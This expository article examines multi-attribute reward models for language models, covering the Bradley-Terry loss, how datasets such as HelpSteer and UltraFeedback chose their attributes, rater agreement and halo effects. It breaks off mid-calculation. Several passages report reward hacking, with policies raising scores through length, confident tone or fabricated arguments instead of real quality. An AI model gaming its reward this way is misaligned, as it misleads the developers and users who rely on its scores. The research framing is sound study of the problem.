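# Reward models trained on multi-attribute ratings, and whether the rated attributes account for human preferences

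## What a multi-attribute reward model is, and what it would mean for its attributes to be enough

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, which stands in for a human judgement of how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models such as chatbots. A multi-attribute reward model scores each response on several named qualities, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and then combines those scores into a single number. The separate scores are appealing because they may show why a response did well, but how far they do so depends on how far the named qualities account for what people prefer.

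Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, describe a dataset of such ratings from the chipmaker NVIDIA and print the guidelines that its raters worked from. One example in the guidelines gives a short passage about blue light and asks for a summary in two sentences. The first response merely copies the opening sentence of the passage. Summary A mentions the risk of eye damage and explains why screens emit so much blue light. Summary B covers similar ground in simpler language. The guidelines score all three on scales from 0 to 4:

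| | Copied sentence | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Correctness | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Helpfulness is the overall judgement here, and the other four ratings might explain it. Anyone choosing between the copied sentence and Summary A would presumably take the summary, but HelpSteer's raters scored each response on its own and never chose between two. NVIDIA later collected both kinds of judgement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes raters who scored two responses on the same five scales, then said which was better and by how much.

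### From human choices to a training signal

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts with a language model that developers have already tuned on responses written by people. As Wang, Xiong and colleagues explain in introducing their multi-attribute model, ArmoRM, developers next gather human judgements of responses and train a reward model to predict them. The language model, now called the policy, then writes new responses. There are too many for people to grade by hand, so the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

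Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences, meaning choices between two responses to the same prompt. The standard method goes back to a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which statisticians used to rank sports teams. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

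Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss turns this into a training target. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

which comes to about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two. Only the difference between the scores enters. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

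*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about people that leads to the formula: every response has a fixed value, each rater perceives that value with a personal bias added, and the difference between a rater's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. The paper also contrasts reward modeling with ranking competitors, as in sport. A public leaderboard of chatbots had 130 competitors and more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so a reward model has to predict scores from features of the text. The statistician Springall wrote the Bradley-Terry score as a weighted sum of measured features in 1973, and a multi-attribute reward model does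 something similar with features that people can name.

An absolute rating, by contrast, is a score for one response on a fixed scale. Converting ratings into choices loses information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues note that a pair with scores 1 and 5 and a pair with scores 2 and 3 both get the label "the second is better". A model can avoid the conversion by learning to predict the ratings directly, through regression. But ratings lose information too. Summaries A and B both have a helpfulness of 4, and a reader may still prefer one. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference, yet raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness.

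### Why researchers wanted named attributes

A single score can reward an unintended quality, and length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three preference datasets, grouped the outputs by length, and measured how much of the gain in reward remained within groups of similar length. For WebGPT, which contains long answers to general questions, 2% of the gain remained, and the average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). The share that remained was 27% for a dialogue dataset and 53% for technical questions and answers.

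They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which steered outputs towards a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length-only policy did one percentage point better than the learned-reward policy. The judges were language models simulating annotators, and they may be biased towards longer outputs, so the win rates are weaker evidence about people than the bins are about reward models. It can also be reasonable to reward length when the extra words carry information.

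Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way a reward model compresses everything people care about, including truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore receive the same score, and training pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce.

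Named attributes looked like a remedy because they would let developers see the problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a reward model whose output shows that 40% of a high score came from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer could then notice the bias and set the weight on length to zero.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, also argue that a policy has fewer ways to hack the reward when it must do well on several attributes at once. In their tests on prompts unlike the training data, averaging an ordinary reward model with a multi-attribute one resisted reward hacking better than two published defences. But when they used the scores to pick the best of many candidate responses, the combination did worse than an ordinary reward model alone, which they put down to the weakness of the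 attribute model. They also measured true quality with another reward model rather than human raters.

The idea has since spread beyond fixed rating scales. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a move from single scores to language models that write a critique before judging, and then to rubrics, which break quality into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) presents a reward model that scores five dimensions and averages them, so each dimension contributes one fifth of its score to the total. A developer can see exactly how the model reached its total, but not whether people's preferences are based on the same five dimensions.

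### A simple model of a judgement

A small equation helps to pin that question down. Write a rater's overall judgement of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,a_k(x,y)+u(x,y)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $a_k(x,y)$ is the level of attribute $k$, such as correctness, and $K$ is the number of attributes. The weight $w_k(x)$ is how much one more point of that attribute changes the judgement. It may depend on the prompt, because safety matters more for a question about poisons than for an arithmetic question, and it may be negative, as for verbosity when the user wants a short answer. $u(x,y)$ covers the latent factors, which are properties of the response that affect the judgement but are not among the $K$ attributes. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, the part of the judgement that would change if the same rater judged the same response on another day. *Reward Modeling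 from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) starts from a similar formulation, with a vector of quality dimensions and weights that depend on the prompt and the two responses being compared.

For a choice between two responses, only differences count. The rater picks $y_1$ when

$$\sum_k w_k(x)\,\big[a_k(x,y_1)-a_k(x,y_2)\big]+\big[u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)\big]+(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)>0.$$

If the difference in noise follows a logistic distribution, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the weighted attributes plus $u$ as the score. In this model, the attributes are enough when $u$ is the same for any two responses to a prompt.

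Take Summaries A and B. Their ratings differ only in complexity, 3 against 2. If raters kept choosing B, the weight on complexity might be negative, or they might like something off the list, such as B's remark about prolonged exposure to screens. One pair cannot settle it. Many pairs can, but only if the latent factors are unrelated to the attributes, and they often are related. With one attribute and a constant weight, a regression of the judgement on that attribute gives

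$$\hat{w}=w+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

on a large sample. If longer answers please raters and also tend to be more correct, part of the liking for length turns up in the weight on correctness. The fit improves and the explanation gets worse. The sum is a simplification as well. It assumes that good coherence is worth the same in a true answer as in a false one, and where that fails, the error ends up in $u$.

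### Three meanings of "enough"

People who say that a set of attributes captures human preference may mean any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Attributes could be enough in the sense that their ratings predict the same rater's overall rating. HelpSteer supports this well. In a linear regression, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. But one annotator gave all five ratings for a given response, so anything that affected that person's view of the response could raise or lower all of them together.

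A more demanding claim is that the attributes predict independent choices, made by other people or by raters who did not score the attributes first. The correlation of 0.90 in HelpSteer2-Preference does not show this, because the same raters gave the scores and then the preferences. Their guidelines also ranked instruction-following and correctness above formatting and clarity, and favored the shorter response when all else was equal. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closer to an independent test, though it used overall ratings instead of choices. One group of crowdworkers marked responses for ten types of error, and a different group rated overall quality by whatever criteria they liked. Six of the ten error types helped to predict the overall ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating the most, and factual errors lowered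 it much less.

The third claim is that these attributes cause people to prefer the response. If it holds, correcting the facts in a response while leaving everything else alone will make people judge it more favourably, and changing something that isn't on the list of attributes will not affect their judgement.

Attribute ratings can predict overall ratings perfectly even if the causal claim is false. For example, a rater who cannot check facts might go by tone, giving a confident response 4 for correctness and 4 overall, and a hesitant one 1 and 1. The correctness rating then predicts the overall rating without error. But correcting every mistake in the confident response while keeping its tone would change neither rating, and making its tone hesitant while keeping its facts would lower both. A second rater with the same habit would choose the same responses, so the correctness ratings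 would also predict choices made independently. The rater's *belief* that the response was correct may even have caused the overall rating, but its actual correctness had no effect. A policy trained on these ratings would therefore learn to sound confident.

Real raters show a milder version of this. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, hid the instruction from the raters, and compared the errors crowdworkers marked with the researchers' own careful annotation of a subset. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the response was assertive. The researchers concede that their annotation is not a neutral standard, but they deliberately varied the tone, which makes this stronger evidence than a correlation.

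Observational data from a larger group suggest the same thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes mattered to them and then rated chatbot responses. The survey did not ask about length, but of the twelve text features the paper measured, length was the most strongly associated with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. Longer responses also seemed more factual to participants.

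When participants gave reasons for a choice, the importance they assigned to an attribute closely followed their own rating of the response on that attribute (a standardised association of 0.55), but hardly followed the text measure designed to match it (0.01). People seem to report what they perceived, but not the cues that produced the perception. This interpretation is tentative because participants gave the reasons and ratings together, after the conversation, and several of the text measures were crude, such as a count of numbers and capitalised words used to measure factual content.

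How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. To rank existing responses, a developer may only need it to predict independent choices. Training a policy requires more, because the policy produces new kinds of response in which the old correlations may not hold. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with a penalty on length. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither problem appeared in the runs without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of evaluation responses can show whether a correction worked or just moved the bias to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set.

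## Choosing which attributes to rate

The parts of human preference that a multi-attribute reward model leaves unexplained depend first on which attributes are rated. Researchers have chosen attributes based on the faults of an existing model, the abilities they wanted a model to have, psychological theory, or the ratings that were available.

### Where the lists came from

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes Open Assistant, a volunteer project that collected public data for training chatbots. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts, answered them in the role of the assistant, and labelled messages. They rated quality, creativity and humor on five-point scales, and other labels covered helpfulness, rudeness and violence. In a separate task, volunteers ranked competing replies. The project stored the ratings "for later analysis and application",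 rather than specifically to explain the rankings.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used this dataset with SteerLM, a method that trains a language model to write responses with requested attribute levels. Some of the responses were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. For HelpSteer, they then chose four attributes that correspond to these faults (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), along with helpfulness as the overall rating. They dropped creativity and humor because these help with writing stories but not with classifying text, and can be out of place in business.

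They added correctness and coherence because they considered both necessary for users to trust a response to any task. They added complexity because people tend to trust experts more, and verbosity because earlier studies had found that people prefer longer answers. The reasons for complexity and verbosity concern what sways a reader, which may differ from what makes a response good. They described the set as "not exhaustive". *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five attributes to rate responses from stronger models.

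Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) chose the attributes in *UltraFeedback* by naming four abilities that a language model should have: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They chose prompts to exercise these abilities and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score every response on all four. They define a truthful response as one grounded in the prompt and in real-world knowledge, and an honest response as one that reflects what the model does and does not know and expresses uncertainty where it should. Truthfulness and honesty are easy to confuse. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses UltraFeedback's prompt templates but swaps the two descriptions, putting expressions of uncertainty under truthfulness and fidelity to the facts under honesty.

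For ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues pooled 19 attributes from existing datasets. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback (a dataset about computer code) supplied five each, and four other datasets supplied one each. They kept near-duplicates, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because people had rated one and GPT-4 had rated the other, under different guidelines. Several of the 19 are overall ratings, so the list reflects what data was available more than a theory of what people like.

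Another approach is to ask the people who will use the models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 participants rate the importance of eight attributes from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with a person's own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely (standard deviation 26). The researchers wrote the eight attributes themselves but also provided a free-text box, which 332 participants used. Some asked for short answers, for privacy, or for a model that admits when it doesn't know. Some wanted the model to sound human, and others didn't want it to pretend to be human.

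*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into how people weigh options, and uses 19 attributes. Nine are norms of communication: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humor and empathy. The other ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and include security, tradition and benevolence. The language model Llama 3 405B rewrote Reddit comments to have more or less of one attribute while keeping the rest the same, and a small model for each attribute learned to tell the versions apart. Nobody rated the comments on these attributes, and the preference data came from Reddit votes. The 19 attributes don't include factual correctness, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can depend on it.

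| Set | Source of the list | Who rated | Scale | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | The project's own labels | Volunteers | Five points | 461,292 ratings of 161,443 messages |
| HelpSteer | Faults in responses from a model trained on Open Assistant | About 200 US contractors | 0 to 4 | 37,120 responses |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer | About 1,000 US contractors | 0 to 4 | 21,362 responses |
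| UltraFeedback | Four desired abilities | GPT-4 | 1 to 5 | 255,864 responses |
| ArmoRM | Existing datasets | People and language models | Rescaled to 0 to 1 | 19 attributes |
| PRISM | Researchers, plus a free-text box | 1,500 participants | 0 to 100 | 8,011 conversations |
| PrefPalette | Sociolinguistics and Schwartz's values | No raters; a language model wrote versions at different levels | Learned score | Up to 100,000 pairs of comments from each of 680 communities |

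### Criteria for a good set

Decision analysts faced the same problem long before reward models existed. They help organisations choose between options, such as sites for a factory, when several goals matter. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, two founders of the field, said a set of attributes should be complete, operational, decomposable, non-redundant and minimal. *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010) gives a similar list and adds that everyone involved should understand the attributes.

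HelpSteer's five attributes are trivially complete, because one of them, helpfulness, is the overall judgement that the other four are meant to explain.

The other four attributes are incomplete, since a polite response and a rude one with the same facts could get identical scores on all of them. The HelpSteer2 guidelines add a sixth, pass-or-fail rating for safety, but it covers only harmful, illegal, profane or biased content. The free-text answers in PRISM suggest other candidate attributes, although a participant who asks for privacy or brevity in a survey may not choose responses on that basis.

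An attribute is operational if raters can score it. HelpSteer's guidelines help by describing each level from 0 to 4, but rating correctness also requires knowledge of the subject. HelpSteer2 filtered out prompts that contained code because its raters lacked the expertise, and raters could mark themselves "unsure" when they could not verify key information. So correctness may be operational for questions about skincare but not for questions about C++.

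Complexity has a different problem, which is that it is defined in two ways. Wang and colleagues' paper introducing HelpSteer describes it as intellectual depth, meaning whether the response would take expertise to write. The guidelines define it mainly by vocabulary and sentence structure. An expert's explanation of a difficult idea in plain words would score high on the first definition and low on the second. The rating levels mix the two, since level 3 refers both to sophisticated vocabulary and to who could have written the response. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory put "unambiguous" first among the properties they want in an attribute, and complexity falls short of it.

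Decomposable means that people can consider the attributes separately and then put the results together. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states one condition for this, preferential independence: the trade-off between two attributes must not depend on the levels of the others. Under conditions of this kind, the value of an option is either a weighted sum of its attributes or a multiplicative function of them. For correctness $c$ and coherence $h$, each scaled from 0 to 1, the multiplicative form is

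$$u(c,h)=k_c\,c+k_h\,h+k\,k_c\,k_h\,c\,h.$$

Suppose $k_c=0.4$, $k_h=0.1$, and a perfect response has a value of 1. The coefficient on the product $ch$ is then 0.5. Perfect coherence adds 0.1 to the value of a completely incorrect response and 0.6 to a completely correct one. This seems closer to how people judge responses than a weighted sum, in which coherence would add the same amount in both cases.

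Attributes are redundant if they count the same concern twice, and HelpSteer's do so in at least one case. A response that makes every point twice can get a lower coherence rating, because the definition of coherence penalises repeated information, and a higher verbosity rating for the same repetition. Correctness also overlaps with helpfulness, because a fully correct response must cover everything the prompt asked for. In HelpSteer2, the two ratings correlated at 0.94. Correlation alone does not prove redundancy, since separate qualities can occur together, but here the definitions overlap too.

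The last criterion, minimality, asks for the smallest set that does the job. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by training their SteerLM model without one attribute at a time. They measured the results on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10:

| Attributes used in training | MT Bench score |
|---|---|
| All | 7.54 |
| Without helpfulness | 7.17 |
| Without coherence | 7.13 |
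| Without complexity | 7.12 |
| Without verbosity | 7.07 |
| Without correctness | 6.92 |
| Without any of HelpSteer's five | 6.90 |

Every removal lowered the score, so no attribute looks unnecessary. But removing correctness alone lowered it about as much as removing all five, which is hard to explain if each attribute contributes separately. With only 80 questions, some of the differences may be noise. The experiment measures how useful the attributes are for training a language model, and an attribute could be useful for that without being a reason for anyone's preference.

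A minimal set can also go out of date. According to Franco and Montibeller, an analyst can build a list top-down, by splitting an overall goal into parts, or bottom-up, by looking for whatever distinguishes the available options. UltraFeedback's list is mostly top-down and HelpSteer's is mostly bottom-up. A bottom-up list depends on the options its makers saw. In HelpSteer, coherence averaged 3.30 out of 4 and correlated at 0.63 with helpfulness. In HelpSteer2, where stronger models wrote the responses, the average rose to 3.64 and the correlation fell to 0.50. Readers presumably cared about coherence as much as before, but incoherent responses had become rarer. Someone who drew up a list from HelpSteer2's responses alone might well leave coherence out, and training a policy on the remaining attributes would do less to keep it coherent.

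### Attributes that evaluate and attributes that describe

Keeney defines an attribute as a scale that measures how far an option achieves an objective. Correctness and coherence fit this definition because, other things being equal, a reader wants more of them. Complexity and verbosity don't fit it, because the guidelines present each as a spectrum, and the right point on it depends on the prompt and the reader.

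In an example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the prompt contains a short paragraph about a pop song and a yes-or-no question about whether the paragraph includes any religious comments. The response "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same answer gets 2 and 3. Both get 4 for correctness and coherence. For other prompts, the extra words would be welcome. The right level of complexity can also vary, since a beginner who asks what gravity is may want a simple answer and a physics student may want a complex one.

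An attribute's relation to preference can also differ between groups of readers. Li and colleagues found that verbosity correlated with votes at 0.12 in a Reddit community where people ask historians questions, and at −0.06 in one devoted to high-quality GIFs. Both correlations are weak, but they have opposite signs, so no single weight on verbosity could suit both communities.

A single weight may be wrong even for one reader and one prompt, because the best level of an attribute may lie in the middle of the scale. Suppose a rater's ideal verbosity is 2 and a response loses value with the square of its distance from 2. Moving from 0 to 1 then adds three points of value and moving from 1 to 2 adds one, while moving from 2 to 3 subtracts one and from 3 to 4 subtracts three. A regression averages over these steps, so the weight it finds depends on how verbose the responses in the dataset are.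 In HelpSteer, verbosity averaged 1.53 and its correlation with helpfulness was 0.26. In HelpSteer2, it averaged 2.00 and the correlation was 0.06, which is roughly what an ideal near the middle of the scale would produce. The HelpSteer2 paper suggests instead that verbosity had come to influence the raters less. The prompts and models also changed between the two datasets, so the averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

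Developers have treated verbosity in opposite ways. When generating responses with SteerLM, Wang and colleagues requested the maximum level of all five HelpSteer attributes by default, including complexity and verbosity. For one of the HelpSteer2 reward models, a search for the weights that worked best on a benchmark gave complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity −0.4.

Replacing verbosity with an evaluative attribute such as "appropriate length" would avoid the problem, because a higher score would always be better. But a developer could no longer tell from a low score whether the response was too long or too short, and a rater who liked a response might call its length appropriate for that reason alone. Descriptive attributes also make causal claims easier to test. An experimenter can lengthen a response or make it more formal and see whether people's choices change, but it is less clear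 what to change to make a response "more helpful". HelpSteer's verbosity falls between the two types. Under its guidelines, raters judge a response's length relative to what the user expects, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings.

### Coarse and fine attributes

Correctness is a coarse attribute because it combines different kinds of error. In HelpSteer's guidelines, a response at level 2 may miss some details, contain misleading information, or include minor hallucinations (statements the model made up). If someone asks for a medicine's side effects, a response that accurately lists half of them and one that lists them all but invents another could both get a 2. A developer who sees only the rating can't tell which fault to fix, and if people mind inventions more than omissions, a single weight on correctness will penalize inventions too little and omissions too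 much.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines deal with this by adding checkboxes. Under correctness, raters can tick boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information, and failure to address a false premise in the prompt. Under coherence, they can tick boxes for repetition, changes of style, and contradictions. However, the paper's reward models predict only the five ratings, not the checkboxes.

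Finer categories can also be ambiguous. The guidelines define the checkbox for false premises in two ways. In the overview, it applies when the response "fails to address" a false premise, but in the detailed instructions, it applies when the prompt "is based on" one. If a response corrects the false premise, a rater would leave the box empty under the first definition but tick it under the second. A reward model trained on such data could learn to penalise responses for false premises in the prompt.

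Cost is the more obvious obstacle to rating more attributes. HelpSteer2 used an average of 3.41 raters per response, so adding one attribute for its 21,362 responses would have required about 73,000 more ratings. The NVIDIA team and its contractor discarded roughly half of all the annotations they collected, so the actual cost would have been higher.

Researchers disagree about whether rating attributes separately makes ratings more reliable. Cui and colleagues argue that it does, because a rater giving one overall score must decide what "overall" means. They trained one version of a reward model on the average of GPT-4's four attribute scores and another on an overall score that GPT-4 gave separately. Across four datasets of human preferences, the version trained on attribute scores predicted the preferred response 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for the other. Most of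 the gap came from one dataset, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. GPT-4 had also seen four responses side by side when scoring the attributes, but only one at a time when giving the overall score. Cui and colleagues note that this alone could have made the attribute scores more consistent. Human raters in HelpSteer2 agreed with one another much more on helpfulness and correctness than on the narrower attributes, which is another reason to doubt that separate ratings are more reliable.

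Li and colleagues take the case for finer attributes further. They object that "broad, pre-annotated scalar ratings" of the HelpSteer kind miss the values that drive people's judgements. Averaged over 45 Reddit communities, their model predicted which of two comments got more votes with these accuracies:

| Attributes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| Nine communication norms | 84.5% |
| Ten Schwartz values | 84.4% |
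| All 19 | 84.9% |

The two lists appear to have little in common, yet either one gives nearly the same improvement, and doubling the number of attributes adds less than half a percentage point. In the community r/humor, the nine norms alone did slightly better (91.8%) than all 19 attributes (91.4%). The model also reads the full text of each comment, so it reaches 83.7% without any attributes. The small gains therefore measure what the attributes add to a black-box reward model, and the same attributes might explain considerably more of the votes if the model had no other input.

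## Collecting ratings, and whether raters can tell the attributes apart

A well-chosen list of attributes is of little use if raters cannot score them separately. If people who like a response give it high marks for everything, five ratings contain little more information than one, and a reward model trained on them learns to predict the same overall impression five times. HelpSteer2 is a good dataset for examining this because Wang and colleagues published their guidelines and measured how far raters agreed and how closely the attributes correlated.

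### How HelpSteer2's raters worked

One person rated each response in the original HelpSteer, while at least three did in HelpSteer2. Each annotator saw a prompt with two responses and rated one after the other on all five attributes. Wang and colleagues had found that rating responses in pairs made the scores better calibrated, since a rater with both responses in mind can give the better one a clearly higher score.

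If the first three helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it. The team then kept only the three ratings that agreed most. In slides about the dataset, Wang and colleagues give the example of a response with helpfulness scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average of all five is 0.8, but the average of the three that agree most is 0.

The team also worked with Scale AI, the company that supplied the annotators, to clarify the guidelines, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns in a conversation. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others. Finally, the team dropped a prompt and both its responses if the three remaining helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than two points, as 1, 2 and 4 do. This removed about 10% of the samples. Through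 all these steps, the team and Scale AI discarded half of all annotations.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares how much two raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of responses to which one rater gives score $i$ and the other gives score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect if both raters used each score as often as they actually do, but ignored the response. Because the formula squares the differences, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

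| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and quality control | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping large disagreements | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of this rise comes from the selection, because keeping the closest three of five scores would raise kappa even if everyone rated at random. The final figures therefore describe only the ratings that were kept, and a new annotator following the same guidelines would probably agree with the others less often.

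The kappa for coherence could be low even if raters were careful, because most responses were coherent and their scores varied little. The standard deviation was only 0.65, against 1.27 for helpfulness. A rough calculation from these figures, which is not in the HelpSteer2 paper, suggests that two raters typically differed by about 0.9 points on either attribute. That gap is small compared with the real differences in helpfulness between responses, but larger than most of the real differences in coherence.

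### Disagreement as error and as taste

Discarding outlying ratings makes sense if they are mistakes, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can also disagree because they have different preferences. Suppose five people rate the helpfulness of a joke-filled explanation as 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4. The three closest ratings average 1.3, while all five average 2.4. If the two people who gave a 4 did so because they enjoyed the jokes, the published score leaves out their preference.

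Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined HelpSteer2's individual ratings, including those the filtering had removed. They inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. In 24% of pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better, not counting pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. In 15%, some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

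The researchers then sorted a small sample of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. In the HelpSteer2 examples, verbosity contributed to 44% of the disagreements, formatting to 32%, errors in a response to 24%, and taste in creative writing and ambiguous prompts to 22% each. One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's strengths, and the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command.

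These percentages are the researchers' interpretations, since they did not ask the raters why they disagreed. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 examples, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.58). But even if errors were twice as common as the researchers found, they would not play a part in most of the disagreements.

The filter checks each response separately, so it can miss disagreement about which response is better. For example, three raters might score a pair of responses for helpfulness, with the first giving 4 and 2, the second 2 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. Neither response has scores more than two points apart, so the pair stays in the dataset. Both responses average 3, so the pair becomes a tie even though two of the raters had opposite preferences.

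People can agree about every rated attribute and still disagree about which response they prefer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a pair for which all seven human raters said that response A was more cautious and response B more direct, yet two preferred A overall and five preferred B. This is a single case, but it shows how a filter based on helpfulness can discard responses that raters perceived in the same way but valued differently.

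### The halo effect

The seven raters in that example could tell caution from directness. Raters find it harder to separate qualities that are all good, because a general impression can influence each rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their soldiers' physique, intelligence, leadership and character. He found the correlations between these ratings "too high and too even". For three of the officers, ratings of physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with ratings of intelligence and 0.39 with ratings of leadership.

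Later experiments tested the effect directly by changing something that should not affect the ratings. In 1974, Landy and Sigall asked 60 male students to grade essays, some of which came with a photograph of the supposed author. The same well-written essay averaged 6.7 out of 9 with a photograph of an attractive woman and 5.9 with one of an unattractive woman.

A high correlation between attributes is much weaker evidence that raters can't tell them apart, because a response that is good in one way may also be good in others. HelpSteer2's responses came from people and from language models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. The weakest models presumably made more factual errors and wrote less clearly, which would make correctness and coherence correlate even if every rater judged them perfectly.

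To see why the ratings alone cannot settle the matter, write a rater's score for attribute $k$ as

$$s_k=t_k+h+e_k,$$

where $t_k$ is the true level of the attribute, $h$ is the effect of the rater's general impression, and $e_k$ is an error that affects only this score. If $h$ is unrelated to the true levels and the separate errors are unrelated to everything else, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_1,s_2)=\mathrm{Cov}(t_1,t_2)+\mathrm{Var}(h).$$

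Two ratings can therefore be correlated because of the responses (the first term) or because of the rater (the second term). The attributes' definitions can also add to the correlation. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) reports that four measures of tutoring quality overlapped in the ratings of both people and language models, and attributes this to the definitions, the raters' perceptions or both.

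One way to separate the two terms is to have different people rate different attributes. If one person scores correctness and another scores coherence, their personal impressions are unrelated and $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ drops out. With HelpSteer2's individual ratings, a researcher could similarly compare one rater's correctness scores with another's helpfulness scores for the same responses. But if a confident tone impresses everyone, all raters share part of $h$, and using different people won't remove that part. That shared part also makes raters agree more, so a high kappa doesn't rule out this kind of halo.

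### Did HelpSteer2's raters separate correctness from helpfulness?

The published agreement figures are enough to check whether the correlation between correctness and helpfulness, 0.943, is higher than it could be if the errors in the two ratings were independent. The calculation below uses figures from the HelpSteer2 paper but does not appear in it.

It starts by treating kappa as the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real differences between responses. Averaging several raters cancels out some of the error, so the average is more reliable than a single rating. For $n$ raters whose single ratings have reliability $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives

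$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With three raters, helpfulness comes to $3(0.791)/(1+2(0.791))\approx 0.92$, and correctness also comes to about 0.92.

Error in the ratings weakens correlations. If the errors in two averages are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b},$$

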